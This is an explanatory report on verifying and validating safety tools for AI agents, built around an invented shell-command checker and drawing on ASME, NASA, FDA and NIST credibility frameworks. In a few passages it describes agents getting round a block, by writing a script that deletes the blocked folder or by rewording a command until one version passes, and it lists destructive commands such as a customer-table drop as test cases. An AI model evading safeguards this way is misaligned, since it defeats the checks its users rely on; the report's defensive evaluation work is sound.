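# Verification and Validation of Safety Tools for AI Agents

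## What it means to verify and to validate a safety tool

Verifying a product means showing that it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validating it means showing that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended use. For software that people add to AI agents to prevent harm, that purpose is to have fewer lost files or leaked passwords than there would be without it, without losing more work than its users can accept. A tool can meet its specification without improving outcomes, so evidence for one claim is seldom enough to establish the other.

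### Agents, harnesses and safety tools

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. The model only produces text. A program called the harness gives it information, carries out the actions its text calls for and returns the results, repeating this until the task ends. A coding agent fixing a bug may search the source files, edit one of them, run the project's tests and read the failures dozens of times. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on how legal frameworks treat AI agents, notes that the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no separate definition of agentic AI and covers agents under its general definition of an AI system.

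A safety tool is any software added to an agent to prevent harm. Guardrails inspect inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. Permission checkers compare each proposed action with a list of what the agent may do, and some refer doubtful cases to a person. Policy engines check actions against rules, such as a payment limit, that an organisation keeps separate from the agent's code. Sandboxes limit what actions can reach without evaluating them, for instance by running the agent on an isolated copy of the files. Products often combine these tools.

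One example will serve throughout: a library that checks a coding agent's shell commands before they run. A shell command is a line of text that instructs the operating system, and some are drastic. `rm -rf build` deletes the folder "build" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The harness sends each proposed command to the library, which returns "allow" or "block". After a block, the harness does not run the command and tells the agent so. The library's specification has three rules:

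- Block every command that would delete a file outside the project folder.
- Block every command that the library cannot parse.
- Allow everything else.

By the definition above, this library is a guardrail. The word can mislead, because NIST (2025) uses it differently in the glossary to its ARIA 0.1 pilot, an evaluation of chatbot-style applications. There, a guardrail is a requirement stating which information the application may share and which it must withhold, not the software that enforces the requirement. For example, a chatbot that must not give away the endings of television series violates its guardrail if it reveals one, and also if it withholds harmless facts about the cast.

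### Boehm's two questions

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known statement of the difference between verification and validation in a 1984 article in *IEEE Software*. In verification, developers ask "Are we building the product right?", and in validation they ask "Are we building the right product?"

The developers of the command checker can answer Boehm's first question by comparing the program with its three rules. They check that the library blocks a command that deletes a file in the user's home folder and allows one that deletes a temporary file inside the project. To answer the second question, they need to find out what damage the agent does in actual use. Perhaps it hardly ever deletes anything outside the project, and users complain instead about commands that overwrite a colleague's work in a shared code repository. The three rules do not cover overwriting, so tests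 derived from them will not cover it either, however many the developers write.

Developers of ordinary software usually answer the second question by asking users. An accountant can tell whether a bookkeeping program produces the invoices she needs. Users of a safety tool see its blocks and interruptions, but not the accidents it prevents. A month without a lost file looks the same to them whether the library prevented three losses or there was nothing to prevent. Their satisfaction is therefore decent evidence of how much the tool annoys them, but weak evidence that it protects them.

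### The simulation standards

Engineers who rely on computer simulations use a stricter version of the same distinction. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes a family of standards on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). VVUQ 1-2022 sets the terminology, and V&V 10-2019 covers computational solid mechanics, which calculates how solid objects bend and break. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module that lists both standards as references, defines simulation verification as assessing how close the numerical answer is to the exact solution of the mathematical model. Model validation assesses how accurate the simulation result is compared with experimental measurements. Uncertainty quantification estimates the total uncertainty in the result from all sources.

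A metal rod with a heater at one end illustrates the difference between verification and validation. The mathematical model is an equation for how heat spreads along the rod. A computer can rarely solve such an equation exactly, so the program divides the rod into short segments and computes an approximate temperature for each. Verification checks these temperatures against the equation, which requires no measurements, while validation checks them against a real rod. Verification comes first because a numerical error can cancel an error in the equation. If the numerical error is five degrees too high and the equation is five degrees too low, the program will match the thermometer on one rod but fail on another where the errors don't cancel.

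Verification has two parts, which ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations*, a brochure for the standards, calls the "verification of codes and solutions". Verifying the code means checking whether the program solves its equation correctly. The engineer picks a case with a known exact solution, runs it with progressively shorter segments, and checks how quickly the error shrinks. In many methods the error is roughly proportional to the square of the segment length, so halving that length should cut the error to about a quarter. If it does not, there is probably a bug.

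A correct program can still give a poor answer when someone runs it with too few segments, so each solution needs its own check. This differs from checking the program because, in the cases that matter, nobody knows the exact answer. The engineer instead estimates the error from how the result changes as the number of segments increases. Suppose that ten segments give a temperature of 81.2 degrees at the middle of the rod and twenty give 80.3. If the error falls fourfold each time the segment length is halved, the difference of 0.9 degrees is three times the remaining error. The remaining error is therefore about 0.3 degrees, and the exact solution of the equation lies near 80.0.

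Each of these activities has a counterpart for the command checker.

| Activity | Heated rod | Command checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code | Run a case with a known exact solution; see whether the error shrinks as it should | Run commands whose correct verdict follows from the three rules |
| Checking a particular calculation | Estimate the numerical error in one temperature | Estimate how reliable the verdict on one command is |
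| Validation | Compare the temperature with a thermometer reading | Compare harm and finished work with the library and without it |

The middle row fits least well, because a rule-based checker returns the same verdict on the same input every time and has no segments to refine. A similar error can still arise with a command such as `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, which deletes whatever folder the variable TARGET names when the command runs. The library may have to check the command without knowing that value, so its verdict can be wrong even if the code applies every rule correctly. The parallel is closer when the checker is a language model, since it may allow a command on one run and block it on the next. Repeating the check shows how much the verdict varies, much as refining the segments shows how much the temperature does.

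The specification for a classifier also has to set maximum error rates, because no statistical classifier blocks every harmful command. It needs one limit on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the tool lets through, and another on the false-block rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Verifying such a tool means estimating both rates from a sample of commands, so the result has a margin of error.

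ASME warns in its module that its concepts are "distinctly different from the systems engineering concepts of V&V". Both of ASME's comparisons concern the accuracy of a number produced by a simulation. Boehm was writing about products, so his concepts apply more directly to a guardrail. The main practice to take from the simulation standards is to state, for every claim of correctness, what the result was compared with. Their concept of context of use is also helpful. ASME applies it by asking, among other things, whether the conditions of validation are close enough to the actual conditions and what would follow if the result were wrong. For a safety tool, the context of use is the agent, users, tasks, threats and settings for which someone makes a claim about it. A buyer can learn little from a result for one coding agent on disposable cloud machines about how the tool would work with a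 different agent on staff laptops that hold personal files. How much evidence a given context demands depends on the stakes, which ASME's V&V 40 standard addresses for medical devices.

### Prediction and intervention

The analogy fails in the last row of the table, although the table doesn't show this. We can compare a simulation's prediction with a measurement of what it predicted. Because a guardrail intervenes, the right comparison is with what would have happened in the same session without it, which nobody can measure.

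Suppose the library blocks a command that would have deleted a folder of photographs. The log would show one successful block in each of these four cases. The block may have saved the photographs. There may have been a backup, so the block saved only the ten minutes needed to restore it. The harness may have had its own confirmation step, where the user would have refused the command anyway. Or the agent may respond to the block by writing a short Python script that deletes the same folder, and the library allows it because it reads only shell commands and the one that starts the script looks harmless.

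Let *Y*₁ be the harm in a session with the tool on and *Y*₀ the harm in that same session with the tool off. The tool's benefit in that session is *Y*₀ − *Y*₁. We cannot measure the benefit in a single session, because the tool is either on or off and we observe only one of the two quantities. We can, however, estimate the average benefit by comparing the average harm in two groups of sessions that are alike apart from the tool. The number of blocks cannot replace this estimate, because a tool that makes four hundred blocks a month could have a large benefit, no benefit, or a negative one.

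A guardrail's benefit can be negative because people and agents adjust to it, unlike a metal rod, which behaves the same after someone has simulated it. Developers who trust the library may stop reading the commands it allows. When the library blocks a command, the agent may drop the task or find a riskier way to finish it. These reactions are part of the tool's effect, but testing the library alone on a list of commands does not measure them.

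The simulation standards do apply in one case, the test environments that supply much of the evidence about safety tools. In these environments, simulated users set simulated tasks, and the results serve as a prediction of how the agent and the tool would behave in real use. One can compare that prediction with observations, allowing for the uncertainty in both, as ASME's V&V 20 standard does for fluid flow and heat transfer. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but no standard on the subject yet, either published or in development.

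### Other uses of the two words

Readers of product sheets for safety tools will find both words used in other senses. The quality management definitions are the closest to Boehm's. In the ISO 9000 standards, verification ensures that design and development outputs meet the input requirements, and validation ensures that the resulting products meet the requirements for their intended use. An older IEEE glossary, however, defined validation as determining whether software "satisfies specified requirements", which is nearly what Boehm meant by verification. In computer security, verification often means confirming someone's identity. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back from training and use to tune a model, so a vendor may call a classifier "validated" because of its score on such data. That score can help verify the classifier if the specification sets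 an error rate, but it doesn't directly measure whether users lose fewer files.

Government and defence documents group verification and validation with testing and evaluation under the abbreviation TEVV. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how AI developers assess military systems, describes verification as ensuring that a system meets its safety specifications and validation as confirming that it fulfils its purpose in its operational environment without unacceptable risk. This puts most of the safety under verification and most of the usefulness under validation, which is sensible for a drone but not for a guardrail, because a guardrail's purpose is safety. Someone who treats every safety question as a matter of verification will conclude that any guardrail that passes its tests protects people.

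*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field, traces the TEVV approach to formal software verification and associates it with guarantees, such as a bound on the worst case. The survey found it to be among the rarest approaches at recent AI venues. According to the survey, TEVV is hard to apply partly because guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which is often missing for general-purpose AI. The command checker's three rules and parser are small enough to understand completely, so strong verification of the library is realistic. But outcomes also depend on the agent whose commands it checks, which is too complex to understand completely.

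NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, uses evaluation as the umbrella term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one method for carrying them out. The draft takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000. In its examples, a software provider verifies an AI system by checking it against a client's specifications, and an organisation validates a system it has bought by checking that it meets the organisation's business needs. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, "requires insight into the user of a system", because it depends on knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements.

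NIST observes that a model's developer knows its workings but is unlikely to know how customers will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. Similarly, the makers of the command checker can verify it alone, but to validate it they need the cooperation of someone who runs agents on real work. Verification also has limits. The outline states that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable" and that some requirements are impossible to make precise enough to verify.

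NIST's phrase "meets its business needs" is too loose for safety tools, because a business can need a tool for reasons other than safety. A bank may buy a guardrail because its auditor wants to see one, and a guardrail that satisfies the auditor meets that need even if it prevents no harm. In this report, validating a safety tool requires showing that it improves outcomes.

NIST's more recent work takes a similar approach. Its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), presents a method for assessing the "real-world impact and outcomes" of AI systems, explicitly including agentic ones. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, summarises the method's four stages: an organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure, measures it and then scrutinises the results. There is no fixed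 list of tests to pass. Marks, a risk consultant, highlights the draft's use of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This could easily happen with a guardrail that its makers have tuned to one published list of dangerous commands.

The draft's terminology is still unsettled. NIST requested comments by 6 October 2026, and the first item it listed was its definitions and uses of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The 2025 outline has also moved slowly. NIST still listed it as a draft outline at the end of July 2026, when its companion project on AI documentation had already reached a first public draft. For now, calling a tool "verified" or "validated" means little unless the author states which sense applies.

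### Four combinations

A tool may or may not improve outcomes, whether or not it meets its specification, so four combinations are possible. The following cases are invented and all use the command checker.

**The tool meets its specification and improves outcomes.** A software company runs coding agents on its developers' laptops. The library passes every test its makers derived from the three rules. The company then turns the library on for a random half of the laptops. Over several months, agents lose files in 2 of every 10,000 sessions on those laptops and in 11 of every 10,000 on the rest. They finish about as many tasks in both groups.

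**Meets its specification but does not improve outcomes.** A second company installs the same library, and it passes the same tests. The company's agents already run in a sandbox that holds only a throwaway copy of the project, so they can't reach any important files outside the project folder. The library blocks a few dozen commands a week, all correctly by its rules. These blocks prevent no harm and slow the agents down, so outcomes get slightly worse. Outcomes may get much worse if the team then decides that the library makes the sandbox unnecessary and removes the sandbox.

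**Fails its specification, does not improve outcomes.** An update to the library renames the field that holds its verdict. The harness still checks the old field name, gets no value, and treats a missing verdict as permission. Every command runs, including those the library would have blocked for being unreadable. The developers still see the library's name in the start-up messages and believe it is protecting them.

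A safety tool can fail its specification and still improve outcomes. One common reason is that the specification was ambitious. For example, a classifier may be allowed to miss 1 per cent of harmful commands but actually miss 20 per cent. It fails its specification, but it still stops four in five harmful commands. If the agents do not find a way round those blocks, users with no other protection are much better off with the classifier than without it.

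The other route is a lucky mistake. The specification requires the library to allow deletions inside the project folder, but because of a bug, the library blocks any command that deletes a whole folder, anywhere. Each such block inside the project folder is an error under the specification. However, the worst losses at this company come from agents that "clean up" project folders containing a day's unsaved work, and the bug prevents nearly all of them. A tester who looks only at the specification will report a defect, and the maintainers will fix it. The next version will pass all its tests, and the developers will start losing their work again. The rule about project folders is what needed fixing, and finding that out required measuring outcomes.

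## Stating the claim and deciding how much evidence it needs

The claim that a library "makes agents safer" cannot fail any test. It names no agent, no users and no kind of harm, and it leaves out what the agents are safer than. A testable version for the command checker might read:

> The company's 200 developers use one version of a coding agent on staff laptops. Over six months, turning on the library cuts the share of sessions that lose a file nobody can restore within an hour by at least half, compared with the harness's confirmation prompts alone. The share of tasks finished falls by no more than two percentage points.

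The details matter because changing any of them could change the result. A newer agent may delete fewer files, or find more ways around a block. Experienced developers may catch commands that beginners would approve unread. With harm defined, evaluators have to count losses rather than blocked commands. Stating the figures fixes what counts as success before anyone has seen the results.

Those figures should depend on how much an incident costs. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the shares of sessions with a loss when the library is off and on. Let *L* be the average cost of a loss, and *c* the average cost per session of running the library, mostly from wrongful blocks. The library is worth having if (*h*₀ − *h*₁) × *L* exceeds *c*. In the earlier software company example, agents lost files in 11 of every 10,000 sessions without the library and in 2 with it. If each loss takes up five hours, the library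 saves 45 hours per 10,000 sessions, or about 16 seconds per session. If wrongful blocks delay developers by an average of 20 seconds per session, the company loses time overall, even though the library prevents about four in five losses.

### Choosing the comparator

The same library can provide a large benefit or none, depending on what protection the agents already have. The invented figures below are losses per 10,000 sessions.

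| Protection already in place | Library off | Library on | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Confirmation prompts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sandbox with a copy of the project | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A vendor has an obvious reason to advertise the top row, but the middle row is the relevant one for a company that already uses confirmation prompts. In that row, the library saves less than two seconds per session.

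The library should be compared with whatever the buyer would otherwise do. That is the present set-up for a company deciding whether to add the library, and the other product for a company choosing between two. Many teams, though, install a guardrail so that they can drop something else. If this company removes the prompts once the library is in place, it goes from 1 loss (prompts alone) to 2 (library alone), even though no row of the table shows the library doing harm. The company may still prefer this because it saves developers' time, but then it should claim that the library saves time and slightly reduces safety.

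A team's working habits can also change when it adopts the tool. A team that trusts the library may start letting agents run overnight. The team should then compare supervised daytime runs without the library against overnight runs with it, because those are the options it is choosing between.

### ASME V&V 40 step by step

Stating a claim precisely does not settle how much evidence it needs. For simulations of medical devices, ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, requires a model to be more credible when a decision relies on it more heavily or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences. The standard is still current. ASME now calls it VVUQ 40 and has added a worked example about part of a knee implant.

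The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, turned the approach in ASME's V&V 40 into nine steps in its own guidance. ASME had not written V&V 40 as a step-by-step guide. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Pathmanathan, 2024) explains the nine steps.

An engineer starts with the question of interest, the question or decision that the evidence has to inform. Pathmanathan advises that it should be about the real world rather than the model, and that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. His example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that engineers anticipate. For the command checker, "Can developers stop approving each shell command on laptops that hold their own files?" is specific enough to answer. "Does the library classify commands correctly?" is about the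 tool, and "Is our agent safe?" is too broad.

The second step is to state the context of use. In V&V 40 this means the model's role in answering the question, including what other evidence will be used. In Pathmanathan's example, engineers combine the simulation with physical fatigue tests. For a safety tool, the statement should also list the backups, prompts and access limits used alongside the tool.

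Model risk comes third. It is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, and it combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of being wrong. People rely on a guardrail's test results when they decide to adopt it, and on its verdicts every day afterwards. A company with ten good studies of a guardrail depends little on any one of them, but it depends entirely on the guardrail's verdicts if the guardrail is its only barrier. From here on, influence means reliance on the verdicts.

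With the risk settled, the engineer chooses which evidence to collect and sets a goal for each aspect of it, which V&V 40 calls a credibility factor. Each factor has a gradation of effort. Pathmanathan's example concerns the number of physical samples in a validation test:

- a single sample
- several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
- a statistically relevant number

A higher model risk calls for a goal further down the list. For the command checker, a similar list might start with testing one deletion command, then a few dozen that the testers thought of, then a sample large enough to put an upper limit on the miss rate.

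The engineer judges the adequacy of the evidence twice. Before collecting any data, the engineer explains why the planned evidence would be enough if the results come out as expected. Afterwards, the engineer assesses whether the evidence actually supports the intended use. Pathmanathan's considerations at this point include whether the tests covered all relevant features and how far the predictions lie from the decision threshold. Distance from the threshold can make up for imprecision. If a company needs its losses to fall by half, an estimated reduction of 80 per cent, with a plausible range from 60 to 90, is imprecise but sufficient. An estimate of 55 per cent with a range from 45 to 65 is more precise but insufficient, because the range includes reductions of less than half. The remaining steps are to carry out the plan and write a credibility report, separate from the simulation's results.

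This method's steps for stating the claim and setting the stakes apply to safety tools much better than its list of tests does. FDA's 2023 guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models, and Pathmanathan lists standalone data-driven models, which would include most guardrail classifiers, as out of scope. He also notes that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests. ASME's subcommittee considers the framework general enough for other disciplines, but a bench test cannot reproduce a developer who stops reading commands because a library is running.

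### Graded scales at NASA and Sandia

V&V 40 leaves each organisation to define its own levels of evidence, but two older frameworks have predefined levels. One is NASA-STD-7009, which NASA developed partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current edition, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has eleven factors, each rated from 0 to 4. Five concern how the model was developed: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of that process. The other six concern a particular use of the model: how well the proposed use matches permitted and earlier uses, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results to changes in the inputs, technical review, and management.

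Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, uses the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). It has six elements, each rated from 0 to 3:

- how closely the model reproduces the system's shape and parts
- how far its equations rest on physics and not on fitting to data
- whether the program solves those equations correctly
- how much numerical and human error affects the results
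- how carefully the team has compared the results with measurements (validation)
- how thoroughly the team has examined uncertainty and the effect of changes in the inputs

Level 0 means individual judgment with little or no assessment. Level 1 requires some informal assessment, level 2 some formal assessment with peer review, and level 3 formal assessment with independent review of essentially everything. An assessor may give a fractional score such as 1.5 on this scale, whereas NASA's scale allows no partial credit.

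| Level | Validation in NASA-STD-7009 | Validation in the PCMM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Judgment only; few if any comparisons with measurements |
| 1 | A clear problem statement and a concept that addresses it | Comparisons for quantities not directly relevant to the application |
| 2 | Agreement with a similar system on some important outputs | Comparisons for some key quantities; some peer review |
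| 3 | Agreement with the real system, in a representative environment, on all important outputs | Comparisons for all important quantities in directly relevant conditions; independent review |
| 4 | Agreement with the real system, in its operating environment, on all outputs over the full range | (no such level) |

It is a mistake to reduce such ratings to one number, as managers like to do. Suppose an assessor adapts NASA's scale to two guardrails and rates both on test data, verification, validation, uncertainty and management. Guardrail A gets 0 for validation and 4 for everything else, averaging 3.2. Guardrail B gets 3 for everything, averaging 3.0. A scores higher even though nobody has checked whether it prevents harm, and no amount of verification can make up for that. Averaging is also doubtful because the levels are only a ranking, so the step from 0 to 1 may not represent the same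 improvement as the step from 3 to 4. ESRD, a simulation software company, describes NASA's charts as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". NASA advises that combining or comparing ratings of different factors "should be avoided", because the factors are largely independent.

NASA's alternative is to set a threshold for each factor and plot it beside the level achieved, so that any shortfall stays visible. The idea goes back to the standard's origins, when *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, separated required from achieved rigour. PCMM assessors also rate the evidence with little or no regard to the project's requirements, which makes it harder to adjust a rating to fit the pass mark. The requirements are considered afterwards. In a presentation on the PCMM, Pilch (2006) said that sufficiency can be discussed only "in an application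 context", and suggested grading rigour by tolerance for risk, from exploratory studies up to decisions based mainly on simulation.

NASA also provides a matrix for judging how much is at stake. It has five levels of influence, from negligible to controlling, and five levels of consequence, from negligible to catastrophic. Work in a red cell is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. In a yellow cell, managers decide with NASA's technical authority whether to follow it, and in a green cell it is not required. Controlling influence is red when the consequences are moderate or worse, and even negligible influence is yellow when they are catastrophic.

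### Frameworks written for AI

The FDA has since adapted V&V 40's first three steps to AI in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI models that produce information for decisions on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance sets out seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the risk, plan the evidence, carry out the plan, document the results, and judge whether the model is adequate.

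The draft's two hypothetical cases show how a second check can lower model risk. In one, an AI model decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of inpatient monitoring. The model's influence is high because it decides alone, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so the model risk is high. In the other case, an AI system inspects images of vials to check how full they are. The consequence is again high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

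Several of the FDA's recommendations suit guardrails directly. Test data should be independent of the data that developers used to build the model, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. Where a person takes part in the decision, the evaluation should cover the person and the AI together. If the evidence falls short, the FDA lists five options:

- add other kinds of evidence, so that the decision relies less on the model
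- test more rigorously or add development data
- add controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

More testing is only one of these. A company with doubts about a guardrail can often put a second barrier behind it instead.

The guidance isn't binding and has no authority over safety tools for agents. It was still a draft when Davies (2026) described it in *The FDA* in February 2026, and it is also labeled a draft on FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. Also in February 2026, NASA (2026) approved a new handbook for its standard, with added guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

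Maghool and Ceravolo (September 2026) propose a broader scheme in *The Gold in Bias*, ranking evidence about AI systems by internal and external validity. Their subject is bias, and they call the ranking a first attempt. Internal validity concerns whether a system's behaviour comes from its intended design rather than a confounding factor. Its levels are I1 for scores on a dataset, I2 for checks across the design process, I3 for formal proofs and structural analysis, and I4 for a combination of several kinds of evidence, including causal tests. External validity concerns whether the behaviour holds up elsewhere. Its levels are E1 for simulations, E2 for benchmarks, E3 for realistic tasks and pilots, E4 for tests that also examine the system's internal workings, and E5 for continuous monitoring in real use.

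The separation is helpful, but the external ladder could mislead a buyer of safety tools. Maghool and Ceravolo rate comparisons with a control group at I4 internally but only E1 to E2 externally, because they consider an experiment an artificial setting. But a company can run an experiment on ordinary work by turning the library on for a random half of its laptops. Monitoring is at the top of the ladder, yet if every laptop has the library, the company has no sessions without it for comparison. Validating a safety tool takes both a realistic setting and a comparison, so a high rating for realism cannot make up for a missing comparison.

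### One library in two settings

The demands on the command checker can differ widely. A hobbyist runs a coding agent on her own laptop, watches it work, and takes hourly backups. She wants the library to catch the occasional mistake she misses. A retailer plans to let an agent maintain its live production database, which holds customer records. The agent's commands would run without an engineer's approval, so the library would be the only barrier.

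The hobbyist can lose at most an hour's work, and she has two other protections. Her case falls in a green cell of NASA's matrix because both influence and consequence are minor. She can read the three rules, try a dozen commands on scratch files to confirm that the installed library blocks what it should, and remove it if it gets in the way. She doesn't need an on/off comparison unless she tells others that the library has been shown to protect people.

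For the retailer, influence is controlling and the consequence could be catastrophic, which is a red cell. Writing down the context of use exposes a problem before anyone runs a test. The agent might issue this command:

`psql -c "DROP TABLE customers"`

It deletes the whole customer table from a PostgreSQL database. It deletes no file outside the project folder in the sense of the first rule, and the library can parse it, so the library allows it under the third rule. A library that meets its specification perfectly would let the agent destroy the records.

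Suppose the makers add a rule that blocks any command that would delete or overwrite customer records. The retailer can now work out the miss rate it needs. If the agent proposes ten such commands a year, and the retailer can accept one loss in ten years, the library may miss at most 1 per cent of them. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent tests would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. The retailer therefore needs to test the library on at least 299 harmful commands, typical of what its agent would produce, and see no misses. By the same standard, ten harmful commands without a miss would rule out only miss rates above about 26 per cent, which is good enough for the hobbyist. Even 299 tests may make the library look safer than it is if the agent rewords a blocked command until one version gets through, because its attempts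 are then not independent.

Live use alone would take far too long to settle the question. The retailer would have about a nine in ten chance of a year without a loss if the miss rate were 1 per cent, and still about a one in three chance if it were 10 per cent. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from a replica of the database, and the retailer must then show that the replica represents the live database fairly.

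The baseline also changes to the retailer's current practice, in which engineers review the agent's proposed changes and run them by hand, because nobody there would give an unguarded agent full access to the database. Compared with that practice, the library saves engineers' time but may well make losses more likely. The retailer has to show that any extra losses stay below a limit it has set in advance, and that the time saved justifies them.

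| | Personal laptop | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the library worth having while I watch the agent? | Can the agent change customer records without an engineer's approval? |
| Comparator | Same laptop and backups, no library | Engineers who review and run each change |
| Influence and consequence | Minor, minor | Controlling, catastrophic |
| Verification | A dozen commands on the installed copy | Every rule and every route to the database, again after each update |
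| Miss rate | No formal estimate | At most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Outcomes | The owner's own experience | A comparison on a replica, then a limited roll-out |
| Review | None | People independent of the vendor and the project team |

The retailer could also reduce the risk by denying the agent's database account permission to delete or overwrite records. The database would then reject such commands even if the library allowed them, so the library's influence might be only minor, which would move the case from red to yellow. Frequent, tested backups would reduce the consequence. Either change may cost much less than gathering the evidence needed to rely on the library alone.

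### Judgment and paperwork

All of this grading depends on judgment, as the standards themselves acknowledge. ASME says that V&V 40 relies on "sound engineering judgment" and is not a quantitative method. NASA says that rating a technical review "may require considerable judgement". Two honest assessors could disagree on whether the retailer's library has controlling or significant influence, and a team that wants to launch has a reason to choose the lower rating.

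A team can also raise its ratings by writing more documents without changing the tool, because many of the levels reward documented procedures. Readers then tend to assume that a higher rating means a more accurate result. PCMM users commonly make this error, although the ratings describe the quality of the assessment. For example, a team that estimates its uncertainty for the first time earns a higher PCMM rating even if its predictions are no more accurate than before.

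Defenders reply that the value lies in the discussion. In a talk reported by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, the engineer Linda Knudsen said that V&V 40 aims to make practitioners "think about the evidence needed". She added that its committee wanted each organisation to take responsibility for determining and communicating its own risk. Sandia's summary, *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, describes the model as a communication tool that must include a discussion of the supporting evidence, and as a way to decide where to spend effort next.

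This is a fair defence of grading as a way to organise an argument. People use judgment to decide how much to trust a guardrail with or without a scale, and a written rating at least gives others something to dispute. But the ratings are still not measurements, and this defence doesn't show that organisations that use them make better decisions. The objection is much weaker when a team sets its thresholds before testing, has someone outside the project do the rating, and attaches the evidence to each level. Nobody can check the retailer's rating of "verification: level 3" unless the file also lists the 299 commands and the library's result for each. With that list, an engineer can look for a command that the testers forgot.

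## Checking the tool against its specification, alone and as installed

The retailer's list of 299 commands and verdicts is the simplest kind of evidence that a tool meets its specification. Developers can get stronger evidence by generating test commands automatically, and stronger still by proving that a rule holds for every possible command. These methods all examine the library by itself. Once it is installed on a laptop, someone also has to check whether the harness sends it the agent's actions and whether the user has left it switched on.

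### Tests with known answers

To write a test of this kind, a developer picks a command, works out the correct verdict from the three rules, and checks that the library returns it. Suppose Ana keeps her project in `/home/ana/app` and the agent works from that folder.

| Command | Correct verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | Allow | Deletes only files inside the project |
| `rm /home/ana/notes.txt` | Block | Deletes a file outside the project |
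| `rm ../notes.txt` | Block | Deletes the same file, written relative to the project folder |
| `rm "notes.txt` | Block | The quotation mark never closes, so the library cannot parse the command |
| `ls /home/ana` | Allow | Only lists files |

Each pass shows only that this version of the library is right about this command. Concluding more means assuming that the library treats similar commands alike and that the developer has read the rules correctly. Testing awkward cases is therefore more useful than adding more easy ones. If the library decides whether a path is inside the project by checking whether it starts with `/home/ana/app`, it will pass all five tests in the table, but it will also treat the neighbouring folder `/home/ana/app-backup` as part of the project and let the agent delete it.

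### Property-based tests

In property-based testing, the developer states something that should be true of all inputs, and a program generates thousands of random inputs in search of one for which it is false. Three useful properties for the command checker are:

- Writing the same path in a different way does not change the verdict.
- If the library allows a command, running it deletes nothing outside the project.
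- If the library can parse a command but blocks it, running it would have deleted something outside the project.

The test program creates a random set of files on a disposable virtual machine, gets the library's verdict on a command, runs the command whatever the verdict, and compares the files before and after. This checks the library against what the shell actually does rather than a developer's understanding of it, and nobody has to work out the correct verdicts in advance. When a command breaks a property, many testing programs look for a shorter command that still breaks it, which makes the bug easier to find.

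The third property is there because a library that blocks everything would satisfy the other two.

Thousands of passes are good evidence only about the kinds of command that the generator produces. If the generator never puts a space in a folder name, the passes don't show whether the tool handles names with spaces. The tests will reveal the `app-backup` mistake only if the generator sometimes creates a folder whose name begins with the project folder's name. The passes also don't give a miss rate for real use, because random commands are not a sample of what an agent proposes.

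### Formal proof

A proof covers every input at once. Its usual form is the Hoare triple, written {*P*} *C* {*Q*}: if the precondition *P* is true before program *C* runs, the postcondition *Q* is true when it finishes. For the core of the command checker, the three parts could be:

- ***P*:** The list `paths` contains every file that the command would delete.
- ***C*:** The program goes through the list. It returns "block" at the first path outside the project, and "allow" if it reaches the end.
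- ***Q*:** If the verdict is "allow", the command would delete nothing outside the project.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here it is "every path examined so far is inside the project". The invariant is true at the start, when the program has examined no paths. It stays true at each step, because the program moves on only if the next path is inside the project. The program returns "allow" only after examining the last path, when the invariant covers the whole list. By *P*, the list contains every file the command would delete, so *Q* follows for a list of any length.

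But the proof assumes *P*. Other code has to build the list from a line of text. If that code misses a file, the library will allow its deletion without contradicting the proof. With the earlier command `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, the library may be unable to build a complete list. The proof also depends on the definition of "inside". If the developers define it by comparing the first characters of paths, every step of the proof is still valid, but the agent can still delete `app-backup`.

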